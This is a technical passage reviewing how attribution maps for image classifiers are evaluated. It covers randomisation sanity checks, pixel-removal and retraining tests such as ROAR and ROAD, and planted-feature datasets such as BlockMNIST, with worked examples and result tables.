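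Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. Suppose that every unit in one group is at least $K$ times as active as every unit in another, and that a randomised unit above them draws its weights from a normal distribution centred on zero. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution exceeds it is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{K}{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\text{number of weak units}}{\text{number of strong units}}}$$

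With $K = 10$ and groups of equal size, this is about 3%. With nine times as many weak units as strong ones, it is about 9%. Regions that excite the lower layers will therefore usually dominate the map, even though the class score has become meaningless. The theorem covers one unit, but for whole networks Binder and colleagues rely on examples.

Skip connections preserve even more, because they carry a layer's input past the randomised weights. Near the output of such a network, the score is roughly

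$$\hat f(x; \theta_R) = A(x; \theta_R) + B(x)$$

where only $A$ depends on the randomised weights $\theta_R$. Any method that satisfies linearity gives a map with a matching fixed part. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores before and after were still strongly correlated, and the LRP maps hardly changed. In that case a faithful map *should* stay nearly the same. A method could get a better score only by adding noise or by leaving out $B$.

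Given these arguments, moderate similarity between maps before and after randomisation is a poor reason to reject a method, especially when the comparison ignores the signs of the attributions. The arguments apply less well to Guided Backpropagation, because Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps did not change even when every layer was random and no learned lower layers remained to explain the similarity.

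### An occlusion test that reverses the ranking

Binder and colleagues also checked whether the methods that do well under randomisation find the pixels that matter to the prediction. They took the 30 highest-scoring squares in each map, replaced them one after another with the same squares from a blurred copy of the image, and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. They averaged these falls over 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the probability substantially more than the plain gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. In the randomisation test on the same networks, Guided Backpropagation did worse than those three methods.

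However, the occlusion test may favour Guided Backpropagation, which highlights fine detail whatever the class. Blurring destroys that detail but barely alters flat areas. Most of the team had also helped to invent LRP, one of the top-scoring methods. They acknowledge that partly blurred images are somewhat implausible and that altering the images another way would give different measurements. Even so, the two tests cannot both rank methods by faithfulness.

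They accept that a map should respond to the weights, but recommend using the similarity score only to check whether it does, not to rank the methods that pass. A refined test could exclude pixels that the lower layers ignore, or subtract the part that passes through skip connections, but it would have to be tailored to each type of network.

### Smooth and Efficient versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the original test, which they called the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). They proposed two replacements in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

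*Smooth MPRT* deals with noise by averaging it out before the comparison:

1. Make 50 copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Compute the trained network's map for every copy and average the maps.
3. Randomise some layers, starting from the bottom so that learned lower layers cannot pass information upwards, and compute the average map again.
4. Measure the similarity of the two averages.

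Smooth MPRT was tried on seven methods, using ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-18. As the noise argument predicts, averaging considerably raised the SSIM of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which counts against them, and barely affected Guided Backpropagation or the positive-only version of LRP. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only about a tenth of the gap. Smooth MPRT also needs 50 times as many maps, and it evaluates a smoothed map that users of the plain gradient never see.

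*Efficient MPRT* drops the comparison between maps altogether. It measures how complex each map is, using the entropy of its scores:

1. Sort the trained network's attribution scores into $B$ bins and let $p_i$ be the share of pixels in bin $i$.
2. Compute the entropy, $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero if all the scores fall into one bin and highest if they spread evenly.
3. Randomise every layer, compute a new map and find its entropy, $\hat\xi$.
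4. Report the relative increase, $(\hat\xi - \xi)/\xi$.

If 90% of the trained network's scores fall into one bin and 10% into another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomisation makes the split even, the entropy rises to 0.69, a relative increase of about 1.1. Hedström and colleagues expect an increase because a random network's output is less certain, so a map that explains it should be less orderly.

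That expectation is the weak point, because entropy depends on how many pixels have each score, not on where they are. The high scores in a map could move from one side of the image to the other and the result would still be zero. A map that went blank would get −1, the worst possible result, even though it had clearly responded to the change in weights.

Hedström and colleagues ran Efficient MPRT on ten methods, using the two ImageNet networks and LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. No method was consistently best. Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Random attributions, which they included as a control, did worse than under the original test, but in some settings LRP's epsilon rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below them by small margins.

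To compare the tests themselves, they altered images or weights either slightly, which should leave a test's results alone, or severely, which should change them. Each test got a reliability score between 0 and 1. The averages over four groups of attribution methods are:

| Data and network | Original | Smooth | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
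| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The new versions ranked first in all 16 combinations of network and method group, Efficient MPRT in nine and Smooth MPRT in seven. The only large gain was for Efficient MPRT on MNIST, and on photographs the differences were mostly within the variation between runs. A test that is consistently wrong can also score well, because the score measures consistency. Hedström and colleagues note that every method they tried changed to some degree under randomisation, so all of them, including Guided Backpropagation, pass the plain yes-or-no test.

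### The test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still run the test on new methods, with varying care. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows the maps for one photograph of a sea lion as VGG-16's layers are randomised from the top down. The animal's overall shape disappears before its edges do, which the paper attributes to the lower layers still being intact. Zimmermann and Loho cite the objections of Binder and colleagues, but still compare versions of their own method by similarity after randomising VGG-16's last three layers.

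Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, shows how much the choice of measure matters. He built a small vision transformer for medical images that produces its own map by adding up evidence from 196 patches. He then compared its maps for 28 images before and after randomising all its weights. The last column of the table gives the overlap between the top 10% of patches in the two maps, which would be about 0.10 by chance.

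| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The network's own map barely changed by cosine similarity, but its ranking of the patches was completely different. This happens easily with smooth maps that have no negative scores. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 although their rankings are reversed. Angelakis therefore warns against relying on cosine similarity. He also calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive method on every measure, but its top patches overlap at more than twice the chance rate,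 the second-highest overlap in the table.

*Playing the Network Backward* leaves out SSIM because of the objections by Binder and colleagues and uses rank correlation and edge histograms instead, although the noise problem also affects rank correlation. After full randomisation of a vision transformer, the map from a version of LRP's alpha-beta rule still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map, the highest of all the methods tested. The paper also compares the routes by which each method passes scores back through the network. These changed greatly as soon as the first layer was randomised, even where the maps stayed similar. The calculation therefore depended on the weights, but much of that dependence was lost in the map, which is the only part a user sees.

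Two studies apply the test to weather models, which predict quantities such as temperature instead of classes. In *GeoXplain* (2026), maps for the Aurora model faded as the randomisation moved from output to input, and collapsed once it reached the part that reads in the data. Maps from Integrated Gradients and RISE became almost constant. This change is a clear response to the weights, but Efficient MPRT could give it a low score.

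The better-designed study is by Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*. They made five random copies of a forecasting model and compared the trained model's maps with the copies' maps, as usual. They also compared the copies' maps with one another and every map with the input data. These controls show how much similarity comes merely from sharing an architecture and an input. They used Pearson correlation for the maps because the many scores near zero would have inflated Spearman correlation, the same problem that MNIST's black pixels cause.

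For forecasts during Hurricane Laura in 2020, the trained model's maps always resembled the random models' maps less than the random models' maps resembled each other. The maps also bore almost no resemblance to the spatial pattern of the input. Results for 100 other predictions were similar. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both did well here, although their maps had kept the outline of the picture in the 2018 tests.

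### What a failure or a pass can establish

Failing a randomisation test counts against a method only if correct maps of the two networks should differ on the task in question, and if the measure doesn't rate maps as similar just because they share zeros, lack signs or are smooth. Comparing maps from random networks with each other, as Lucatelli and colleagues did, is an easy way to check the measure. Guided Backpropagation fails when only the last layer changes. This failure meets the first condition when the question is why a network chose one class over another, and the proofs about the method's backward rule support the same conclusion, so there is good reason not to use it for that question. The failure doesn't rule out using the method to find which of two objects a specially trained network responds to, which is the task Yona and Greenfeld set it.

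Passing a randomisation test establishes much less than failing one. In the study by Angelakis, RISE had the lowest overlap between its top patches before and after randomisation, almost exactly at the chance level. But on the trained network, its ranking of patches had a correlation of only 0.011 with the effect of covering each patch, compared with 0.001 for random attributions. Angelakis used 128 masks per image, whereas RISE normally needs thousands, so its maps probably changed so completely because they were already mostly noise. The plain gradient also passes, which shows that its maps depend on the weights, but testing whether they mark the pixels that matter requires changing the pixels.

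## Removal tests: deleting the highlighted pixels

If a map ranks the pixels correctly, deleting the top ones should damage the prediction quickly, and deleting the bottom ones should hardly affect it. Removal tests check this directly and have become the standard way to score new attribution methods.

### Deletion and insertion curves

In its simplest form, often called pixel flipping, the test has four steps:

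1. Rank the pixels of an image by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a fill value, such as black, grey or a blurred copy of the image.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record the probability of the original class.
4. Replace the next group of pixels and repeat until none are left.

The recorded probabilities form the *deletion curve*. A good ranking makes it fall early, so a small area under the curve is better. The *insertion curve* runs the other way, from a blank image to which the experimenter restores the highest-ranked pixels first, and there a large area is better. As *Beyond Output Faithfulness* defines it, the deletion area is an average over the fractions $q$ of pixels replaced:

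$$V_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} p_c\big(x \text{ with its top fraction } q \text{ replaced}\big)$$

Suppose that an image has four white pixels and that the probability of its class is $0.05 + 0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3$. The fourth pixel has no effect. With a black fill, the results are:

| Order of the pixels | After 1 deletion | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Deletion area | Insertion area |
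|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (correct) | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (reversed) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Random, on average | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Deleting pixels in random order also eventually lowers the probability, so a deletion area of, say, 0.35 means little unless it is compared with the area for a random order.

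In this example the two curves agree about which order is best. On real networks they often don't. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* scored many methods on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50 and a black fill:

| Method | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.395 | 0.117 |
| Plain gradient | 0.257 | 0.125 |
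| Integrated Gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 |

Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score in the comparison and the worst insertion score, probably because its top pixels are scattered. Blackening scattered pixels spoils the texture of the whole photograph, but restoring the same pixels to a black canvas gives the network little to recognise. If so, both scores depend on how the network responds to scattered changes as well as on which pixels matter.

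### Altered images and the choice of fill

The main objection to these tests is that deleting pixels produces an image unlike any the network was trained on. The probability may fall because the deleted pixels supported the prediction, or merely because the altered image is so different from the training images.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of what a network needs, so the first network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

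The size of the effect depends on the fill. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested this on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. They ran the same deletion test with four ways of removing a patch. "Black" and "white" were values far outside the range of the scans, the third fill was the lowest intensity in each scan, and *attention masking* left the patch out of the transformer's calculations altogether. These are some of the deletion areas, where lower is better:

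| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When Poolpol and colleagues filled the removed pixels with black, confidence collapsed whichever pixels they removed. The best method was barely distinguishable from a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the same maps were clearly better than random. The top two methods also swapped ranks depending on the fill. The effect of the fill is large, but the ranking of methods may not carry over to other models, because the test set had only 116 scans and the classifier was right on 57% of them.

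They also warn that some attention-based maps don't depend on which class the user asks about, whereas Grad-CAM's do. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM over all three classes, its deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random baseline of 0.512. They also switched to absolute gradients for the averaged version, so removing the class information may not explain the whole increase. Still, comparing a class-specific map with one that ignores the class partly tests whether each method used the class information.

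Every way of filling in deleted features favours some attribution methods over others. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026), which explains predictions from people's genetic variants, describes two examples. Resetting each top-ranked variant separately treats the variants as independent, which favours attribution methods that do the same. Moving the altered genotype to the nearest one observed in a real person favours the paper's own method. The paper reports both versions but bases its argument on the first, which is biased against its method.

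### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' answer to the problem of strange images is to train a new network on them. Their test, *RemOve And Retrain* (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
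4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

Retraining accustoms the network to images with deleted pixels, but the test then measures what a new network can learn from the pixels that remain. For the network that recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a correct map marks the snow, and ROAR deletes it. The new network then learns to recognise the wolf itself, so its accuracy stays high and the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the one being explained, and that redundant features can make a good ranking score badly. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the deleted pixels were very probably informative to the original model too.

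They also illustrated the need for retraining with artificial data. Each example has 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0$$

where $z$ is the signal, $\eta$ is noise that all the features share, and $\epsilon$ is a little separate noise for each. The vector $a$ is zero except in its first four places, so only four features contain the signal. Hooker and colleagues deleted the other 12 first, which they regard as the worst possible order. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until those 12 features, 75% of the total, were gone.

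"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" treats the drop in performance after deleting the 12 features without retraining as a false alarm, but the drop at least partly reflects what the model uses. The 12 features contain the shared noise $\eta$, so a linear model can use them to subtract that noise from the other four. A model fitted to all 16 features therefore depends on the 12, although a new model can do without them. Deletion without retraining measures a network's use of the deleted pixels together with its reaction to unfamiliar inputs, while ROAR measures what a network could learn from the pixels that remain.

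### What ROAR found

Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, on Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and on Birdsnap (photographs of birds). They built 540 altered data sets, half of them for a companion test that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each. Besides the attribution methods, they tested a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which is a simple edge detector. Neither uses the network. The ImageNet accuracies after retraining, where lower is better, include:

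| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65% | 69.13% | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 72.89% | 71.61% | 65.94% |
| Plain gradient | 72.94% | 70.97% | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17% | 72.03% | 68.20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 72.29% | 71.18% | 70.38% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 69.35% | 41.55% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 69.24% | 39.23% | 10.41% |

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random rankings, except that Guided Backpropagation did slightly better when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages signed gradients, didn't help. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which discard the signs, did far better than random on all three data sets, whether applied to plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation.

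The plain gradient's poor result here, after it had done well in the randomisation tests, comes partly from how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels. They used signed values, so the pixels with the most strongly negative gradients ranked last and stayed in the picture longest. On Food 101, networks trained on only the top tenth of the pixels by plain gradient reached 78.82% accuracy, and networks trained on only the bottom tenth reached 78.36%. A random tenth gave about 68%. The gradient had separated informative pixels from uninformative ones, but the signed ranking put the informative ones at both ends.

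Squaring the gradient before ranking gives the same order as taking absolute values. Squaring improved all three basic methods, but only to slightly better than the random ranking. Keeping the sign therefore explains why they had done *worse* than random, but not why squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did so much better.

### When the shape of the hole reveals the class

Retraining creates another problem because the new network can learn from the pattern of deleted pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A perfect map marks the object, and the experimenter replaces the marked pixels with grey. The retrained network can still locate the object from the grey patch, so its accuracy stays at 100% and the perfect map scores as worthless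 under ROAR.

They express this through mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of deleted pixels and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask alone, and the third offsets it only to the extent that the altered image conceals the mask. In the left-or-right task, the remaining pixels add 0 bits, the mask contains 1 bit, and the third term is 0 because the hole is visible in the altered image, so the total of 1 bit comes entirely from the mask.

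To test whether this happens in practice, Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks from CIFAR-10 images without showing it any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. Class information in masks may also help explain Hooker and colleagues' result on Food 101, where a tenth of the pixels, chosen by gradient, was much more useful than a random tenth.

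To hide the deletion, Rong and colleagues fill each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours instead of a constant colour. Each direct neighbour has a weight of $1/6$ and each diagonal one $1/12$. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new pixel gets $4 \times 0.6/6 + 4 \times 0.3/12 = 0.5$. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the filled pixels by their smoothness.

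The new fill made the ranking of methods depend less on the order of deletion. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, once deleting the most relevant pixels first and once deleting the least relevant first. With a constant fill and retraining, the rank correlation between the two was −0.01. Smoothed Integrated Gradients, for example, was the worst of the four variants of Integrated Gradients in one order and the best in the other. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61, and smoothed Integrated Gradients was the best of the four in both orders.

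Retraining also became almost unnecessary. When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, up from 0.15 with a constant fill. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the result *Remove and Debias*, or ROAD. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour. But agreement between versions of a test doesn't prove that any of them is right. The study also has no result for the plain gradient, because the eight methods it tested were variants of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

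### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can often do without a deleted pixel if its neighbours survive. Deleting a solid region removes the neighbours too. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two random rankings on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. One deleted scattered pixels and the other deleted a single rectangle of the same area. With half the image gone, retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy after the scattered deletion and 28.2% after the rectangle. With 90% gone, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. The rectangle would therefore have looked like an excellent attribution method, even though neither ranking used any information about a network.

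Blurring a map makes its highest-ranked pixels clump together but can't add information about the network, because it uses only the map. Yet when Song and colleagues blurred various maps on three data sets, the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78, so hiding the mask doesn't remove the bias toward clumped pixels.

They also prove that a map can score better after losing all information about the model. In their example, the label equals the first of two pixels, and the map ranks one pixel or the other highest depending on the model. If every map is replaced with a fixed one that always ranks the first pixel highest, the ROAR score is perfect. But the fixed map is the same for all models, so it explains none of them.

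This bias probably accounts for some of the success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to delete whole objects, while the others deleted pixels spread over the image. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth by construction, should benefit too. It did well in ROAR tests on CIFAR-10 in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) and in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), while Integrated Gradients did badly in both. The 2021 paper suggests that smoothness gave Grad-CAM its small lead over the paper's own method, and smoothing that method's maps closed the gap.

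### DiffROAR: the top pixels against the bottom ones

ROAR has no direct comparison between the pixels that a map ranks highest and those that it ranks lowest. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, supplied one. They keep only the top-ranked fraction $k$ of the pixels in every image, set the rest to zero, and train a new network on the result. They do the same with the bottom-ranked fraction $k$ and subtract:

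$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k \text{ kept}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k \text{ kept})$$

If a model reaches 60% accuracy from the top 10% of the pixels and 70% from the bottom 10%, the result is −10 points, so the map has the order backwards. A random ranking gives zero on average. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the absolute size of the plain gradient, which avoids the problem with signs. As a second control, they used the gradient of a linear model, which ranks the pixels in the same order for every image.

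The results for ordinary networks varied with the data:

- On SVHN, photographs of house numbers, the gradients of a perceptron with two hidden layers had a positive DiffROAR at every fraction below 100%.
- On Fashion-MNIST, the same kind of perceptron did no better than a random ranking or the linear model at most fractions.
- On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a set of 80,000 photographs in ten broad classes, the gradients of deep convolutional networks had a *negative* DiffROAR when under 40% of the pixels were kept. The pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest.

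Adversarially trained networks did much better. Their DiffROAR was positive at every fraction for the perceptrons and mostly positive for the convolutional networks. On SVHN with 10% of the pixels kept, they beat the ordinary perceptron by roughly 10 to 30 points. Training against larger attacks increased the advantage on all four data sets.

Some of that advantage may come from the masks. Setting pixels to zero is a constant fill, so the shape of the mask can reveal the class here too, this time in the map's favour. If the gradients of an adversarially trained network trace the object, the retained pixels will form a silhouette that a new network can recognise. Subtraction would cancel this effect only if the top and bottom masks revealed the class equally well. They do at $k = 50\%$, because each mask is the other's complement, but may not at 10%.

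Fashion-MNIST adds a further complication because its background is already black. If zero means black, deleting a background pixel changes nothing, and keeping one shows only that there is no clothing there. Shah and colleagues themselves considered the lack of known correct features a key weakness of retraining tests, and built the BlockMNIST data set to get around it.

### High scores by another route

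Once a test becomes standard, researchers can design methods to do well on it. Gu and colleagues' method, TRACE, searches for the regions that best preserve the prediction, which is very close to what the insertion curve measures. In one of their examples, starting an ordinary search from a TRACE mask raised the insertion area from 0.772 to 0.889. Because such a search aims for a high insertion score, achieving one is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same score from a method that never used the test.

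*Beyond Output Faithfulness* optimised the insertion curve directly. For each of five fractions of the image, the method adjusts a soft mask until the visible part gives the highest possible class score. Each smaller mask is nested inside the next larger one, and the map is the average of the masks. On ResNet-50 the method reached an insertion area of 0.849, far above Grad-CAM's 0.563, but its maps were fragmented and noisy, and its deletion area of 0.207 was the worst in the comparison.

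Two further tests showed that the masks triggered the class in ways that had little to do with the original prediction. In the first, the experimenters ran the optimisation on an all-black image, which contains no evidence for any class. ResNet-50 still assigned the resulting patterns to the requested class in 97.1% of cases.

In the second test, the experimenters switched off channels in a late layer for each photograph, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered the class probability most, until that probability had halved. They then recomputed the insertion curve with those channels off. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM kept 43% of its area under the curve, RISE kept 38% and the optimised masks kept 82%. The optimised masks' score therefore came mostly from channels on which the original prediction had depended much less. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any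 method's score.

The paper calls this *pathway rerouting*. The optimised masks are an extreme case, and the established methods all have fairly similar scores on this measure. But the result shows that a high insertion score alone does not prove that the map marks the evidence the network used.

### What to compare a removal score with

Grundy (2026), in *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. She trained a classifier that recognised 33 types of tumour with 93.1% accuracy from the expression, or activity, of 60,660 genes. For each tumour type, she replaced the ten highest-ranked genes and measured the fall in the classifier's margin, which is the correct class's lead in score over its rivals.

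| Ranking of the genes | Fall in the margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input | 28.6 |
| Attributions from an untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average expression of each gene | 17.1 |
| Plain gradient | less than 1 |
| Random genes with matching expression | less than 1 |

Removing the genes ranked highest by gradient times input lowered the logit far more than removing random genes. But attributions from an untrained network produced about 70% of the same fall, and choosing the most active genes produced 60%. The remaining 9 logits or so of the fall depend on what the classifier learned. Grundy found the same problem with biological plausibility. Genes chosen by average expression or by an untrained network also matched known biological signatures more often than expected by chance.

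The plain gradient does as badly as a random choice of genes, but it measures sensitivity, while the test measures contribution. A gene can have a steep gradient but be barely active in the tumour, so replacing it may change the input very little.

The same bias is stronger on MNIST with a black fill. Most of the pixels are already black, so deleting them does nothing. A ranking by brightness erases the whole digit within about the first fifth of the deletions, whatever the network has learned. Gradient times input does the same if pixels are ranked by its absolute value and every stroke pixel has a non-zero gradient. A ranking by the plain gradient may place many black pixels among the early deletions. A removal test on MNIST therefore needs a brightness ranking as a control, or a fill that changes black pixels too.

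Any removal test should at least include a random ranking, which shows how much damage the fill does by itself. For smooth maps, Song and colleagues' rectangles suggest that the random deletions should form clumps about as large as the map's. Comparison with an edge map, such as one from a Sobel filter, shows whether the method has found more than outlines. On ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed, the Sobel map did slightly better than the signed plain gradient.

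An untrained network is the most demanding of these controls because it has the same architecture, receives the same input and is analysed with the same attribution method. It connects removal tests with randomisation tests, which check whether the map changes when the weights are made random. Here the experimenter tests whether the pixels highlighted in the trained network's map matter more to that network's prediction than the pixels highlighted in the untrained network's map. A map of fresh noise would fail this test, even though it can pass a randomisation test.

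## Planted-feature tests: data in which the right answer is known

In a planted-feature test, the experimenter builds images in which only certain pixels carry information about the label, trains a network on them and checks whether the attribution map marks those pixels. The test deletes no pixels, so it avoids the strange images that cause problems in removal tests. Its weakness is that the network may not use the same pixels that determine the label.

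### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues built the data set BlockMNIST after their DiffROAR tests suggested that the gradients of ordinary networks often rank pixels badly. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked vertically in random order. One block contains an MNIST digit, a 0 or a 1, which determines the label. The other, the *null block*, contains a square crossed by diagonal lines, whatever the label.

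A perceptron and a ResNet-18 both reached 99.99% accuracy on new images. Shah and colleagues set every pixel of the null block to zero and found that the networks' predictions stayed the same for almost every image. They concluded that the networks relied only on the digit, so a correct map should leave the null block dark. But the plain gradient highlighted both blocks. The same thing happened with 2s and 4s, 3s and 7s, and all ten digits.

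In a second version, BlockMNIST-Top, the digit is always in the top block, and the gradients of networks trained on these images highlighted only the digit. In the original BlockMNIST, an image's gradient also highlights places that carry the label only in other images, which Shah and colleagues call *feature leakage*. A network trained on BlockMNIST has to recognize digits in either half, so it stays sensitive to digit-like marks in the half with the null block. A BlockMNIST-Top network only has to recognize digits in the top half, and its accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, barely better than guessing, when the experimenters moved the digit to the bottom. They also ruled out the random starting weights as the source of the stray gradients, since the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as before and uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

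Leakage also shows the difference between sensitivity and contribution. Drawing a digit over the null block would probably change the score, and the gradient correctly reflects that. Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight, but point out that a viewer could easily mistake the bright null block for a reason behind the prediction.

Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion marked both blocks too. The occlusion result is the surprising one, because that method uses no derivatives and measures how the output changes when part of the image is covered. If covering the null block changes the output, the network depends on that block to some degree. The blanking check doesn't rule this out, because it was based only on the predicted label, and a class score can fall considerably before the label changes. Some of what looks like leakage may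 therefore be real dependence on the null block.

### Leakage in ten coordinates

Shah and colleagues also made a data set simple enough to analyse by hand. Each input is a list of ten numbers, and the label is +1 or −1. One of the first five numbers, chosen at random, equals the label, and the other nine are zero. An input with the label −1 might be

$$x = (0, 0, -1, 0, 0,\; 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$$

The simplest way to find the label is to add up the first five numbers. A linear model does this, so its gradient is the same for all five, whichever one carries the label. Shah and colleagues also trained a network with a hidden layer of 10,000 units. Its gradient was the same for all five numbers too, although such a network could have given each number its own units.

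Their proof shows how this can happen. Let $s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$. Without its constant factors, the network in the proof is

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s)$$

For the input above, $s = -1$ and the score is −2, which is correct. Between $s = -1$ and $s = 1$ the formula reduces to $2s$, so the network is linear on this data. A small change to $x_1$ affects the score exactly as much as the same change to $x_3$, although only $x_3$ carries the label.

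Multiplying the gradient by the input would fix the map here, because the four silent coordinates are zero, but it wouldn't fix the maps for BlockMNIST, where the lines in the null block have nonzero pixel values.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers inputs made of $d$ blocks, each of which may contain several numbers. One block from the first half carries the signal, and every block also contains a little noise, of size at most $\eta < 1/(10d)$. If $L$ is the training loss and $x_j$ is block $j$, then for every input

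$$\left\| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} \right\| = \begin{cases} c > 0 & \text{for } j = 1, \dots, d/2 \\ 0 & \text{for } j = d/2 + 1, \dots, d \end{cases}$$

The gradient is equally large on every block that could carry the signal and zero on the blocks that never do.

The proof assumes a network with one hidden layer of infinitely many ReLU units. It also assumes that training reaches a *max-margin* solution. With the size of the weights fixed, this is a network whose worst score on the training data, counted in favour of the correct label, is as high as possible:

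$$\arg\max_f \; \min_{(x,y)} \; y \, f(x)$$

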